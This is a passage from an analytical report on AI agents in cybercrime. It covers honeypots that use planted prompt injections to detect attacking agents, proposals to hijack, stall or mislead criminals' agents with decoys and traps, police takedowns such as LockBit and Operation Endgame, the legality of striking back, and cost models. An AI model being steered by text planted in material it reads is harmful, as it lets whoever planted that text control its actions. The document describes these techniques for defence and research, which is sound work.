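The highest totals come from the website of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* and amount to about one potential agent per 1.2 million attempts and one confirmed agent per 5.5 million. The rate of potential agents stayed about the same while the number of attempts doubled.

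A simple script can make thousands of attempts, so the honeypot's total is much higher than the number of people attacking it, and the share of attackers who use agents could be higher than one in a million. Attackers who choose their targets carefully also have little reason to visit an unknown server that looks easy to break into. The operators of the espionage campaign, for example, selected large technology companies, banks and government agencies.

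Current agents usually ignore crude injections, so Palisade's honeypot could also miss the most capable agents. A low count may reflect better agents as well as a scarcity of them. A confirmed agent isn't necessarily a criminal's, since one run by a researcher or hobbyist trying out a new tool would look the same.

Later honeypots rely more on behaviour to identify AI agents. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* summarises an experiment with a fake website that contained planted instructions and false passwords. Within hours, a visitor sent the site 58 requests in 19 minutes through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The visitor switched between several tools, picked the false passwords out of hidden notes in the page and changed its approach partway through. This behaviour suggests an agent, but it comes from a single visitor, and a skilled person using scripts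 could produce some of it.

### No known hijack of a criminal's agent

The visitors that passed Palisade's injection test are the closest case so far of a defender hijacking real attacking agents. If they were agents, they followed text that the defender had planted, but this only revealed that they were agents. Palisade doesn't report taking control of them or learning who operated them.

Anthropic, Hugging Face, OpenAI and the honeypot projects record no case in which a defender turned a criminal's agent against its operator. Anthropic banned accounts, and Hugging Face closed the way in, replaced passwords and rebuilt machines. These measures work whether the intruder is a person or a program, and they don't depend on an agent following planted text.

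Nobody has publicly shown a defender hijacking a criminal's AI agent during a real intrusion, so the main evidence that defenders can hijack attacking agents is still the laboratory results from Mantis and its successors. A successful hijack could have happened in secret. The defender would have good reason to keep quiet, because attackers would add a filter as soon as they learned about it and because striking back might have broken the law.

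## What takedowns of criminal infrastructure achieved

In a takedown, police, courts or companies seize or disable criminal infrastructure, such as servers, accounts and domains (website addresses). Takedowns began long before criminals had AI agents, and they are the longest record of what happens when someone attacks the attackers' own systems. They show how often defenders can reach an attacker's systems and how fast the attacker can replace them, but not whether planted text can mislead an agent. Criminals have often replaced websites within days but taken much longer to win back customers and trust.

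### Emotet and LockBit

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Its operators rented out access to these computers, and their customers installed other malware on them, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of the servers that controlled the botnet. The infected computers then connected to police servers instead of the criminals' servers, and in April the police used that connection to remove Emotet from them.

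Few technical takedowns have been so thorough, yet Emotet was back by mid-November. Computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, had begun to download a new version of Emotet. The police had taken the servers and cleaned the infected machines, but the program's code survived, as did its operators' ties to other criminals who could supply new victims. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of takedowns published that April, had warned that if police leave part of a botnet running or don't prosecute its operators, the operators can revive it and make it harder to take down again.

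The British-led operation against LockBit in February 2024 targeted the group's business as well as its servers. LockBit was a ransomware service whose core team supplied the malware and ran a leak site, where it published data stolen from victims who refused to pay. Outside hackers, called affiliates, carried out the break-ins and took a share of the ransoms. LockBit accounted for 25 per cent of victims listed on such sites in 2023, about twice its nearest rival's share, according to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on*.

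On 19 February, police seized LockBit's main website and the servers behind it. They also arrested two men, one in Poland and one in Ukraine, and the United States imposed sanctions on two Russians, as Sophos' *LockBit* recounts. Britain's National Crime Agency said it had compromised the group's entire internal system, and it took cryptocurrency and keys that could unlock victims' files. LockBit's administrator later said the police had probably got in through a flaw in PHP, a common web programming language, after the administrator had neglected to install an update, the kind of mistake that LockBit's affiliates looked for in victims.

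The police then used LockBit's own leak site to publish information about the group, and in May they named the administrator. Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving* explains that this was a deliberate attack on the group's credibility. Affiliates have to trust the core team to pay them and keep their identities secret, and victims have to believe that paying will get their files back.

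LockBit had a new leak site within a week of the takedown, but its income seems to have fallen sharply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis that put LockBit's average payout at about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. Between 2020 and May 2023, American victims paid $91 million across about 1,700 attacks, or roughly $53,000 per attack. The comparison is rough because the earlier average includes attacks that earned nothing, while the later averages may count only victims who paid. If so, income per attack fell even more than these figures suggest.

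LockBit's systems also remained vulnerable. In May 2025, an unknown intruder published a database from the website the group's affiliates used, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses that database. LockBit nevertheless released a new version of its ransomware that September.

A takedown can help victims before the criminals know about it. According to Security Magazine's *Countering ransomware*, investigators spent seven months inside the systems of another ransomware group, Hive, and secretly passed decryption keys to 336 victims. Those victims would have benefited even if Hive had rebuilt everything the next day.

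### Operation Endgame

Police have since tried repeated action instead of single large strikes. Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024, targets malware that criminals use early in an attack to get into a computer or steal its passwords. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the campaign took down about 300 servers in May 2025 and disrupted seven kinds of malware. One of them was TrickBot, which had helped Emotet return.

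In the next phase, in November 2025, authorities took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers and arrested a suspected malware operator in Greece (Infosecurity Magazine, *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*). By then DanaBot, one of the May targets, had resurfaced (TechRadar, *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*).

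A similar pattern appeared in 2026. Eurojust announced in *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) that a week of action in June had neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to three malware services, including StealC, which steals passwords. In November, police seized another 235 servers and 257 domains. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that 102 of those servers belonged to StealC. They may have been replacements or machines that the police missed in June, but either way StealC still had a large network five months after the first seizures.

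Server counts measure police activity rather than crime prevented. The stolen data that police recover is more directly useful. In June, the Dutch police found more than 24 million logins from 384,000 computers on the seized servers, according to Politie's *Operation Endgame*, and set up a website where people could check whether theirs were among them. Once someone changes a stolen password, criminals can't make it work again by renting another server.

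Takedowns may also be getting faster. AI helped investigators and Microsoft disable more than 200 malware servers in the June operation, according to Schurter (2026) in *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*.

### What happened to attacks after takedowns

The best measurements of what takedowns achieved come from a less sophisticated crime, distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many booters forge the victim's address on small requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers can count these attacks by running honeypots that imitate such servers.

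Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, analysed weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They modelled the long-term trend and seasonal pattern to estimate how far attacks fell below the expected level around various events. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests in December 2018, attacks were 32 per cent below that level for ten weeks. After police closed Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21 per cent for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which the researchers attribute to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

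The longest-lasting effect began in October 2016, when, after a phone call from an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. No server was seized, but attacks fell by 30 per cent for 13 weeks, probably because customers had trouble finding a seller.

These estimates may overstate the effect of police action, because the researchers first looked for periods with unusually few attacks and then matched them to events. In their model, attacks were 40 per cent below the expected level for eight weeks from late October 2018, until the FBI's takedown in December. The researchers link this drop to a court case about another DDoS tool. The takedown may therefore have prolonged a drop that had already begun.

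Other evidence suggests the takedown did have some effect. Seven services went offline at once, and the booters' own published totals fell sharply. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and also found a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues describe that reduction as smaller than the one they found, perhaps because Kopp's team studied a shorter period and didn't adjust for the season.

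A larger campaign followed four years later. The FBI seized the domains of 48 booters in December 2022, and police seized those of 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four datasets covering July 2021 to June 2023. The percentages below are changes from the expected number of attacks, calculated from the paper's model coefficients. The last column covers Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

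| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, forged-address and similar attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

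Attacks fell in all four datasets, but in two of them they had fallen just as far the previous Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat the drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. The drop lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave of seizures had no statistically significant effect in any dataset.

The booters themselves came back even faster. Of the 48 in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. The operators seem to have learned from the first wave, since the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours to two, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

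Most customers of the seized booters didn't follow them to their replacement sites. The seized sites had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and the sites that replaced them after the first wave settled at around 5,000, even though most had nearly the same names. The takedowns did lasting damage to many individual sellers, but attacks recovered because new small booters opened and the two largest survived both waves.

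Measures aimed at customers may work better than seizing websites. For six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters (DDoS-for-hire services) that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the takedown studies provide, because the American figures serve as a comparison group, which those studies lack.

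The NCA also set up fake booters before the 2022 seizures and revealed their existence the following March. Few people visited them for long, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that they undermined trust, since any new booter might be run by the police. Criminals' customers can thus become warier of decoys, much like the attacking agents in the *Rouxii* experiments.

### A comparable measure for ransomware

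Victims of ransomware often keep quiet, so nobody has a full count of attacks. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) instead collected 12,250 victims named on the leak sites of 134 groups up to March 2024, and looked at what each group did after police or others acted against it. They found 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free decryption tools and seized leak sites. Twelve came after the group had already stopped or changed its name. After the other 17, seven groups stopped, eight continued and two changed their names.

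Seizing the leak site seems to have worked better than the other measures. Groups stopped after five of the eight interventions that included a seizure, compared with two of the nine that didn't. But if seizures made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

Some of the groups that appeared to stop may have continued. DarkSide's leak site disappeared in May 2021, but Meurs and colleagues couldn't tell whether the police or the group had shut it down. They report elsewhere that DarkSide returned under another name. Hive's operators said they had sold their software to a new group.

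Many groups would have stopped without police action. The study cites an estimate that the average strain of ransomware lasted only 70 days in 2022. It tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, which would be true even if the police had no effect. A better test would compare these groups with similar ones that the police left alone.

Comparing victim counts before and after an intervention can also mislead when the two periods differ in length. LockBit named 1,574 victims before the February 2024 operation and 19 after it, a fall of 99 per cent, but the data end only two weeks after the operation. The daily rate fell by about half, from 2.7 in the 249 days before the operation (672 victims) to about 1.4 afterwards. Two weeks is too short to show whether that fall lasted.

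Leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay. If a takedown convinces victims that a group can't be trusted to return their files, more of them may refuse to pay, and the group's site could list more victims even as its income shrinks.

### Displacement and trends that hide the effect

Affiliates can take their skills to another group. Duo's *Challenges remain in evaluating ransomware crackdowns* reports that ransomware attacks fell noticeably in the month after the Hive takedown, but Hive's affiliates soon moved to LockBit and BlackCat, and attacks rose again. S-RM (2025), a security consultancy, observed that Akira, Play and RansomHub quickly took over LockBit's market share after the operation against it, while attacks overall kept rising.

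Attacks can increase even when a takedown prevents some of them. Suppose a group carries out 25 per cent of all attacks, the police destroy it, and its affiliates take 80 per cent of their attacks to rivals. The takedown then prevents only 5 per cent of all attacks. If attacks would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent that year, the total still rises by about 4.5 per cent. Comparing the two years' totals would miss the takedown's effect, and counting all the destroyed group's attacks as prevented would overstate it fivefold.

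Broader trends can also make a takedown look more effective than it was. Ransom payments across all groups fell by about a third in 2024, according to Chainalysis. The police action against LockBit may have contributed, but better backups and a growing reluctance to pay may have too. The drop in LockBit's income therefore can't all be credited to the police.

Displacement can concentrate customers in fewer services, which makes the market easier to disrupt next time. After the FBI's 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. Collier and colleagues point out that taking down that service would then be especially disruptive.

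### Storm-2139 and what an AI-run operation needs

Microsoft has carried out a takedown against a criminal network it calls Storm-2139, which resold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The network collected customers' API keys from public sources, used them to reach the service and got around its safeguards. Buyers used the access to make harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. Someone who wanted to run an attacking agent on a stolen commercial account could use the same kind of supplier, though this case didn't involve break-ins by AI agents.

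Microsoft sued in a US federal court in December 2024. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says the seizure led members to speculate about who would be identified, and some wrote to its lawyers to blame others in the network. Police tried to create similar distrust around LockBit. The case shows that the network could be reached through the courts, but it is unclear how much the takedown reduced the trade because Microsoft has not published a count of misuse before and after the seizure.

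How long a takedown stops an AI-run operation depends on which part takes longest to replace. Software is the quickest to replace because an attacker can keep copies of the harness, instructions and a downloadable model in several places, so seizing one server removes only one copy.

Accounts take longer to replace, depending on the supply. A provider can ban an account or cancel a stolen key at once, but the attacker may have bought dozens. Resellers are more likely to be the weak point. When Webstresser closed, several smaller booters that had been reselling its attacks disappeared too. Vu and colleagues found that the ten largest suppliers handled 97 per cent of the automated requests that reached the seized booters. If many attackers get their AI access from a few resellers, seizing one reseller could stop many attackers at once.

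Police could learn more by keeping a reseller running. Dutch police kept Hansa, an illegal online market, running and watched new customers arrive from a rival that had just closed. Anyone who secretly controlled an AI reseller's server could read everything that attackers' agents sent through it. Automated customers might also be slow to notice a seizure. Months after the first wave, one customer's software was still sending hundreds of attack requests a day to a seized booter, which no longer carried them out.

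Computing power can't be copied, so an attacker who has downloaded a model may still need rented or hijacked machines to run it. The supply of these machines depends on how many poorly secured AI servers remain online and how carefully rental companies check their customers. Small models that run on ordinary computers avoid this problem but are usually less capable.

Criminal groups have been short of skilled people, though AI may change that. In a presentation of their research, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage booters' servers, because the job needs some technical skill but is tedious and low in status. An AI agent could do much of this work. Groups might then recover faster from a takedown and have fewer employees for the police to arrest or turn into informants, but each arrest would do more damage to the group.

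A damaged reputation hurts only criminals who need other people's trust. LockBit needed the trust of affiliates and paying victims, and Storm-2139 needed the trust of customers. A state espionage group does not depend on any of these, so exposing it may do little harm beyond the loss of accounts and servers. Reputational damage has been the most lasting effect of takedowns so far, but it may not hurt the group behind the best-documented AI-run espionage campaign.

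### Who may strike back

Governments hold most of the legal power to attack criminals' systems. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and has no exception for victims who retaliate. Members of Congress proposed one in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither bill passed. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also forbids unauthorised access, whatever the target has done.

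Police can get legal permission to break into computers. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue warrants to search a computer remotely when its user has hidden its location, and a single warrant can cover infected computers across much of the country. In Britain, senior police officers can issue warrants to interfere with equipment in serious criminal cases, normally with a judicial commissioner's approval. RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* describes police in several countries using such powers to break into criminals' systems and to remove malware from victims' devices, often without telling the owners first.

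A company can ask a civil court to order a domain registry or hosting company to hand over a criminal's website, as Microsoft did. The company then doesn't have to break into anything. This works best when the registry or host is in the court's jurisdiction. In the first wave of booter seizures, 43 of the 49 domains were registered in the United States. In the second wave, nine of 13 were, which suggests that some operators had moved elsewhere.

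A decoy on the defender's own network is the safest form of private action. The defender can plant a false password and record who tries it without accessing anyone else's computer. At the other extreme, Mantis's active mode, which gives the defender control of the attacker's machine, looks like unauthorised access under both countries' laws. The defender could argue that the attacker's agent chose to run the program. That would probably fail in Britain, where the offence covers causing a computer to do something in order to gain access, because the defender wrote the text that got the agent to run the program for that purpose.

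Text that stalls or halts an agent falls between these cases. The defender never enters the attacker's computer, and the agent fetches the text itself. But American law also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly transmitting a command, and it counts making a program or data less available as damage. An instruction designed to trap an agent in endless folders could arguably qualify. The argument seems weaker for text that only leads a model to refuse, and no court appears to have ruled on either kind.

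Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI. Their recommendation came from a July 2022 workshop, before agents that run commands were widely used. It concerned attacks on AI in general rather than victims who hijack a criminal's agent.

A company that strikes back also risks damaging a hospital's or a university's machine instead of the attacker's, because attackers run agents on AI servers that they have hijacked. Police can make the same mistake, but they have to explain their target to a judge first.

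That process takes time, which a victim may not have. The best attacking models in Tracebit's tests needed only minutes to do something critical, and most companies couldn't even contact the police that quickly. So during a break-in, a company has to rely mostly on what it can lawfully do on its own network, although police and courts can take away the attacker's servers later.

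## Effects on the balance between offence and defence

An AI agent can expose its owner to attack and still be worth having. Suppose a company's mail agent saves $2 million a year in staff time, costs $300,000 to run and loses $730,000 through hijacks. The company is $970,000 better off. The agent may also add less than $730,000 of harm, because without it employees would read the same emails and fall for some of them. If their mistakes would have cost $400,000, the agent adds $330,000 of harm.

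Even so, this agent shifts the balance towards attackers, because the company has gained staff time rather than security and is now easier to rob. A security agent, by contrast, is meant to prevent break-ins. If it prevents $3 million of harm and attackers do $500,000 of harm through it, it shifts the balance towards defenders. In advising against using agents for cyber defence, AI Now considers the harm attackers could do through them but not the harm they might prevent. Similarly, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that the spread of AI through the country's technology "almost certainly presents an increased attack surface", but this covers only the risk, not any benefit.

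A security agent can also do more harm than good, even if nobody hijacks it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared agents that respond to simulated intrusions with a policy of doing nothing. Every response disrupted the network, so doing nothing was best when the researchers counted only whether systems stayed available. Against one simulated attacker, attacks had to do about 30 per cent more damage before any agent was worth using, but against another, a trained agent would still have beaten doing nothing if attacks had done 30 per cent less damage.

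### A model of each side's losses

The parts of exposure can be put into two formulas, one for a company whose agents read outside material and one for an attacker whose agents run into decoys:

defender's yearly loss = outside items read × share hostile × hijack rate × loss per hijack

attacker's loss = targets × share with decoys × halting rate × (cost of a run + chance of losing shared infrastructure × its cost)

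Shared infrastructure means anything the attacker uses against many targets, such as servers, accounts and stored passwords. The halting rate is the share of runs against decoy-protected targets that end without a break-in.

All the figures in this example are invented. A company's agents read 10,000 outside items a day, or 3.65 million a year. One in 10,000 items is hostile, or 365 a year, and 1 per cent of those hijack an agent. At $200,000 per hijack, 3.65 hijacks a year cost the company about $730,000.

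An attacker sends agents against 1,000 targets, 5 per cent of which have decoys. The decoys halt 80 per cent of the runs that meet them, so the attacker loses 40 runs. Each lost run wastes $15 and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing $20,000 of infrastructure, so the average cost is $215 per lost run and about $8,600 in total. If half of the targets had decoys, the attacker would lose 400 runs, or 40 per cent of its targets, at a total cost of about $86,000.

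The $730,000 is one company's loss over a year, while the $8,600 is an attacker's loss over a campaign against 1,000 companies, so the ratio between them does not show that defenders are 85 times as exposed. The attacker's figure also leaves out what the halted runs might have stolen. If each had a one in ten chance of earning $50,000, the attacker missed out on $200,000 in expected earnings.

A defender can lose more from an attack than the attacker gains. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a defender invests first and an attacker responds, with the defender's loss set at twice the attacker's gain. The paper describes its numbers as illustrative rather than fitted to data on real attacks, so this ratio is an assumption.

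Because the offence-defence balance concerns how costly it is to attack successfully, a more useful result is the attacker's cost per break-in. Suppose that one in ten of the runs that decoys don't halt succeeds:

| Targets with decoys | Runs halted | Break-ins | Attacker's total cost | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $15,000 | $150 |
| 5% | 40 | 96 | $23,000 | $240 |
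| 50% | 400 | 60 | $95,000 | $1,583 |

Most of the increase comes from lost infrastructure. If the attacker lost nothing but the runs, a break-in would cost only $250 when half of the targets had decoys.

### The inputs that matter most

The defender's formula multiplies all its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them causes a tenfold error in the answer. The cost of a run matters less in the attacker's formula, which adds it to a much larger expected loss of infrastructure. If a run cost $150 instead of $15, the average loss per halted run would rise only from $215 to $350. Of the other inputs, those with the widest range of plausible values matter most.

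For defenders, one of these is the share of items that are hostile. Check Point's detectors flagged nearly 1 per cent of prompts in May 2026, while a survey of the web found one planted injection per 78,000 addresses. With the other invented figures unchanged, the company would lose about $73 million a year at Check Point's rate and $94,000 at the web survey's rate. Neither rate measures the hostile share of what a typical company's agents read.

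The hijack rate is almost as uncertain. In Anthropic's tests of a single model, it ranged from 0.1 to 57 per cent depending on the task and the attacker. The average loss per hijack is also hard to estimate, since most hijacks might cost nothing and a few might cost millions.

How often an attacker's agent is halted depends on the quality of the decoys. Wang and colleagues' 13 fixed tricks prevented no break-ins overall, while their adaptive decoys prevented all 29 that had succeeded without a defence. No source gives the share of companies that use decoys, or how often the operator of a halted agent loses more than that run.

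*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. In this model, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does. It can also weaken any AI the defender deploys, so the more AI the defender deploys, the more the attacker gains from learning to defeat it.

As companies adopt agents, the share of hostile items in what those agents read may rise. If a company doubles the amount its agents read and the hostile share doubles too, its losses quadruple. Proofpoint observes that criminals still profit from deceiving people, which suggests that much of this rise may be yet to come.

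### What it costs an attacker to lose an agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published prices that can replace the invented $15. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, on which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models.

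The NCSC estimates that a full attempt costs about £65, as reported in *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a Tech Trenches blog post on the economics of AI security. According to the post, this suggests that attackers are increasingly limited by money rather than expertise, because paying for more processing improves results without extra skill.

A cheap run may not get far. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Stronger models can complete the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. According to NIST, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed it once in ten attempts.

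If an attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283 on average. Decoys that stop half of the attempts would double that to $567. LockBit earned roughly $53,000 per attack on American victims between 2020 and 2023, so the increase would matter little to a criminal with similar income.

Tricks that waste an agent's tokens are an even weaker deterrent. To cost an attacker $1,000, a defender would have to make the agent process about 1.2 billion tokens at Opus prices, or 84 billion at DeepSeek's. Any operator can set a spending limit that ends the run long before then. Stalling an agent still gives the defender time to respond, which is probably worth far more than the money the attacker loses.

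Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that when attempts are this cheap, an attacker who wants to profit from many victims needs only a small success rate.

These prices cover only computing, though. AISI's tests start after the attacker has got into the network, and "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real network, a halted agent may alert the defender, who then closes the way in. The attacker has to find another way in before the next attempt, and the token price doesn't include that work. Losing an agent therefore matters little to an attacker who can move on to another victim, but it may be a serious setback for one who needs this particular victim.

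Defenders also have to notice an attack. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes running agents against a test copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials. If a company had only the basic system, an attacker could have made many attempts without triggering an alert.

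Attackers are already taking advantage of the low prices. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower costs largely to ready-made attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It saw the ARTEX framework most often. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, their decoys and router kept ARTEX out of real applications. That makes their result more relevant to current attacks than most laboratory findings, although criminals could modify ARTEX to recognise such decoys.

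The NCSC also said that these attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness. A company can therefore make an attacker's runs fail by fixing its known flaws, without having to deceive the agents.

Better models may reduce that protection. AISI's newest test network, Zero Energy, is hardened and has no deliberately planted attack route. Two OpenAI models still compromised it without human help, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As fewer attacks fail for lack of skill, defenders will depend more on detecting, misleading or halting the agents that get in.

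### Where published assessments disagree

Published forecasts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders first. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) judges that AI has so far helped defenders on balance but warns that this could reverse. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect attackers to gain more in the short term and think defenders may overtake them later.

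Withers expects a reversal mainly because the best models are expensive to run. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but an advanced AI model costs money every time it runs. A company may not be able to afford to run the best model on everything it has to protect, while an attacker can afford to use it against a few promising targets. Withers also expects attackers to tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders, which is one of the asymmetries Lohn describes.

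Later evidence only partly supports the cost argument. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents hacking challenges and questions about recorded security incidents, and tracked what each agent spent. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4 per cent with a limit of $2.10. On the incident questions, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

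Extra spending could therefore improve attackers' results more than investigators'. This also means an investigator with a small budget loses little by not spending more. The best investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9 per cent of the available points in a run that cost about $29. The incident data had been public for years, so the answers may have been in some models' training data, and the scores may be too high.

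AISI's exercise on its own platform also suggests that computing isn't yet the main cost of defence. One model used under £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The larger cost was the time experienced engineers spent sorting real problems from false or exaggerated ones. Withers's argument may apply better to engineers' time, because a company with ten times as many systems needs roughly ten times as much of it, while an attacker can try an exploit to see whether it works.

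Guo and colleagues base their forecast on economics and on differences between attackers and defenders. They found in 2025 that AI had influenced attack more than defence, although researchers had demonstrated most AI-driven attacks on software only in experiments. The NCSC's reports of incidents across several sectors show that such attacks have since moved into ordinary use, as Guo and colleagues' short-term forecast implied. These incidents don't show whether defenders will catch up.

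Lennart Maschmeyer of the Georgia Institute of Technology makes a stronger case for an eventual defensive advantage in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026). Maschmeyer argues that attackers benefit at first because companies adopt AI slowly and spend much of their effort on compliance. In the long run, he expects defence to gain more because AI is good at detecting patterns, which defence depends on, and bad at the creativity and deception that the most ambitious attacks require.

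The evidence for this is mixed. Maschmeyer writes that Hugging Face detected the intruding agents "almost instantly", but they stayed for about two and a half days. AgentSnare also casts some doubt on claims that AI is weak at deception, because a small model wrote decoys that fooled much stronger ones. However, that experiment tested a defender deceiving other models, not an attacker deceiving human security staff.

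In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warn that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers, but they also describe four stages through which defence might develop. AI would first help specialists find flaws, and companies would then make that work routine. Later, software developers would find and fix flaws automatically before release. Finally, organisations would use agents to repair the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the supplier. Adkins, Evron and Schneier call all of this speculation and give no dates.

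### How much the assessments count attacks on AI

None of the four assessments estimates how much either side would lose through attacks on its agents. Withers treats such attacks as part of the reliability problem and compares them to an autoimmune disease. If a system can isolate suspicious machines or restrict accounts, an attacker might trick it into locking out the defenders, and the danger grows with the system's authority. The OpenSec experiments, in which agents often disconnected the wrong machines, support this concern.

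Withers also suggests that better AI could remove one of attackers' weaknesses. Attackers usually have to direct an intrusion from outside, and defenders can detect the traffic this creates or take over the servers behind it. An agent that needs no direction could work with little or no outside contact. However, Lohn notes that an agent running entirely on the victim's machines has to use a small model.

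Guo and colleagues list prompt injection among the security problems of AI and expect new risks as developers combine models with conventional software. They recommend building stronger protections into these combined systems. Adkins and colleagues don't discuss attacks on the AI itself. Their final phase would create an attractive target, because an agent that reads outside code and can change any program a company runs is easy for attackers to reach and would do great harm if they hijacked it.

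Only Maschmeyer makes attacking the intruder's AI a main recommendation, proposing systems that mislead agents, waste their tokens and trap them with prompt injections. Maschmeyer also advises defenders to test their own agents against these techniques. Judging by AISI's prices, wasting tokens will probably achieve little unless it also slows the intruder down, and fixed injections rarely work on current models. Misleading agents with decoys that fit their task has much better experimental support.

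Including attacks on AI would probably strengthen the case for a short-term advantage to attackers, because companies are adopting agents faster than they are installing decoys designed for attackers' agents. The long-term effect is less clear because it depends on whether companies limit their agents' powers and whether decoys become common, and the four assessments don't forecast either.

### Large companies, small companies, criminals and states

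Large companies have the most to lose from hijacks, because their agents read more outside material and can reach more valuable systems. They also have the most resources to deal with hijacks, including staff to restrict permissions, money for monitoring and decoys, and perhaps the hardware to run their own model if a commercial one refuses to help. Maschmeyer expects the largest organisations to gain most from AI defence, since detection improves with more data.

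Hijacks may be a minor risk for a small company. If its agents read 100 outside items a day, with the same invented hostile share and hijack rate as before, it would suffer one hijack every 27 years on average. If each cost $50,000, the expected loss would be about $1,800 a year. Unpatched software would probably be a greater danger, as the NCSC's findings suggest.

The company couldn't justify spending much to prevent that loss. Tech Trenches calculates that running one unit of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI service for security teams, all year costs about $35,000, though Microsoft includes some use in its most expensive licences. The post compares this with the average cost of $0.28 per attack task for DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's tests. The comparison is unfair because one figure covers a year and the other a single task, but it shows how a fixed cost can exclude small defenders.

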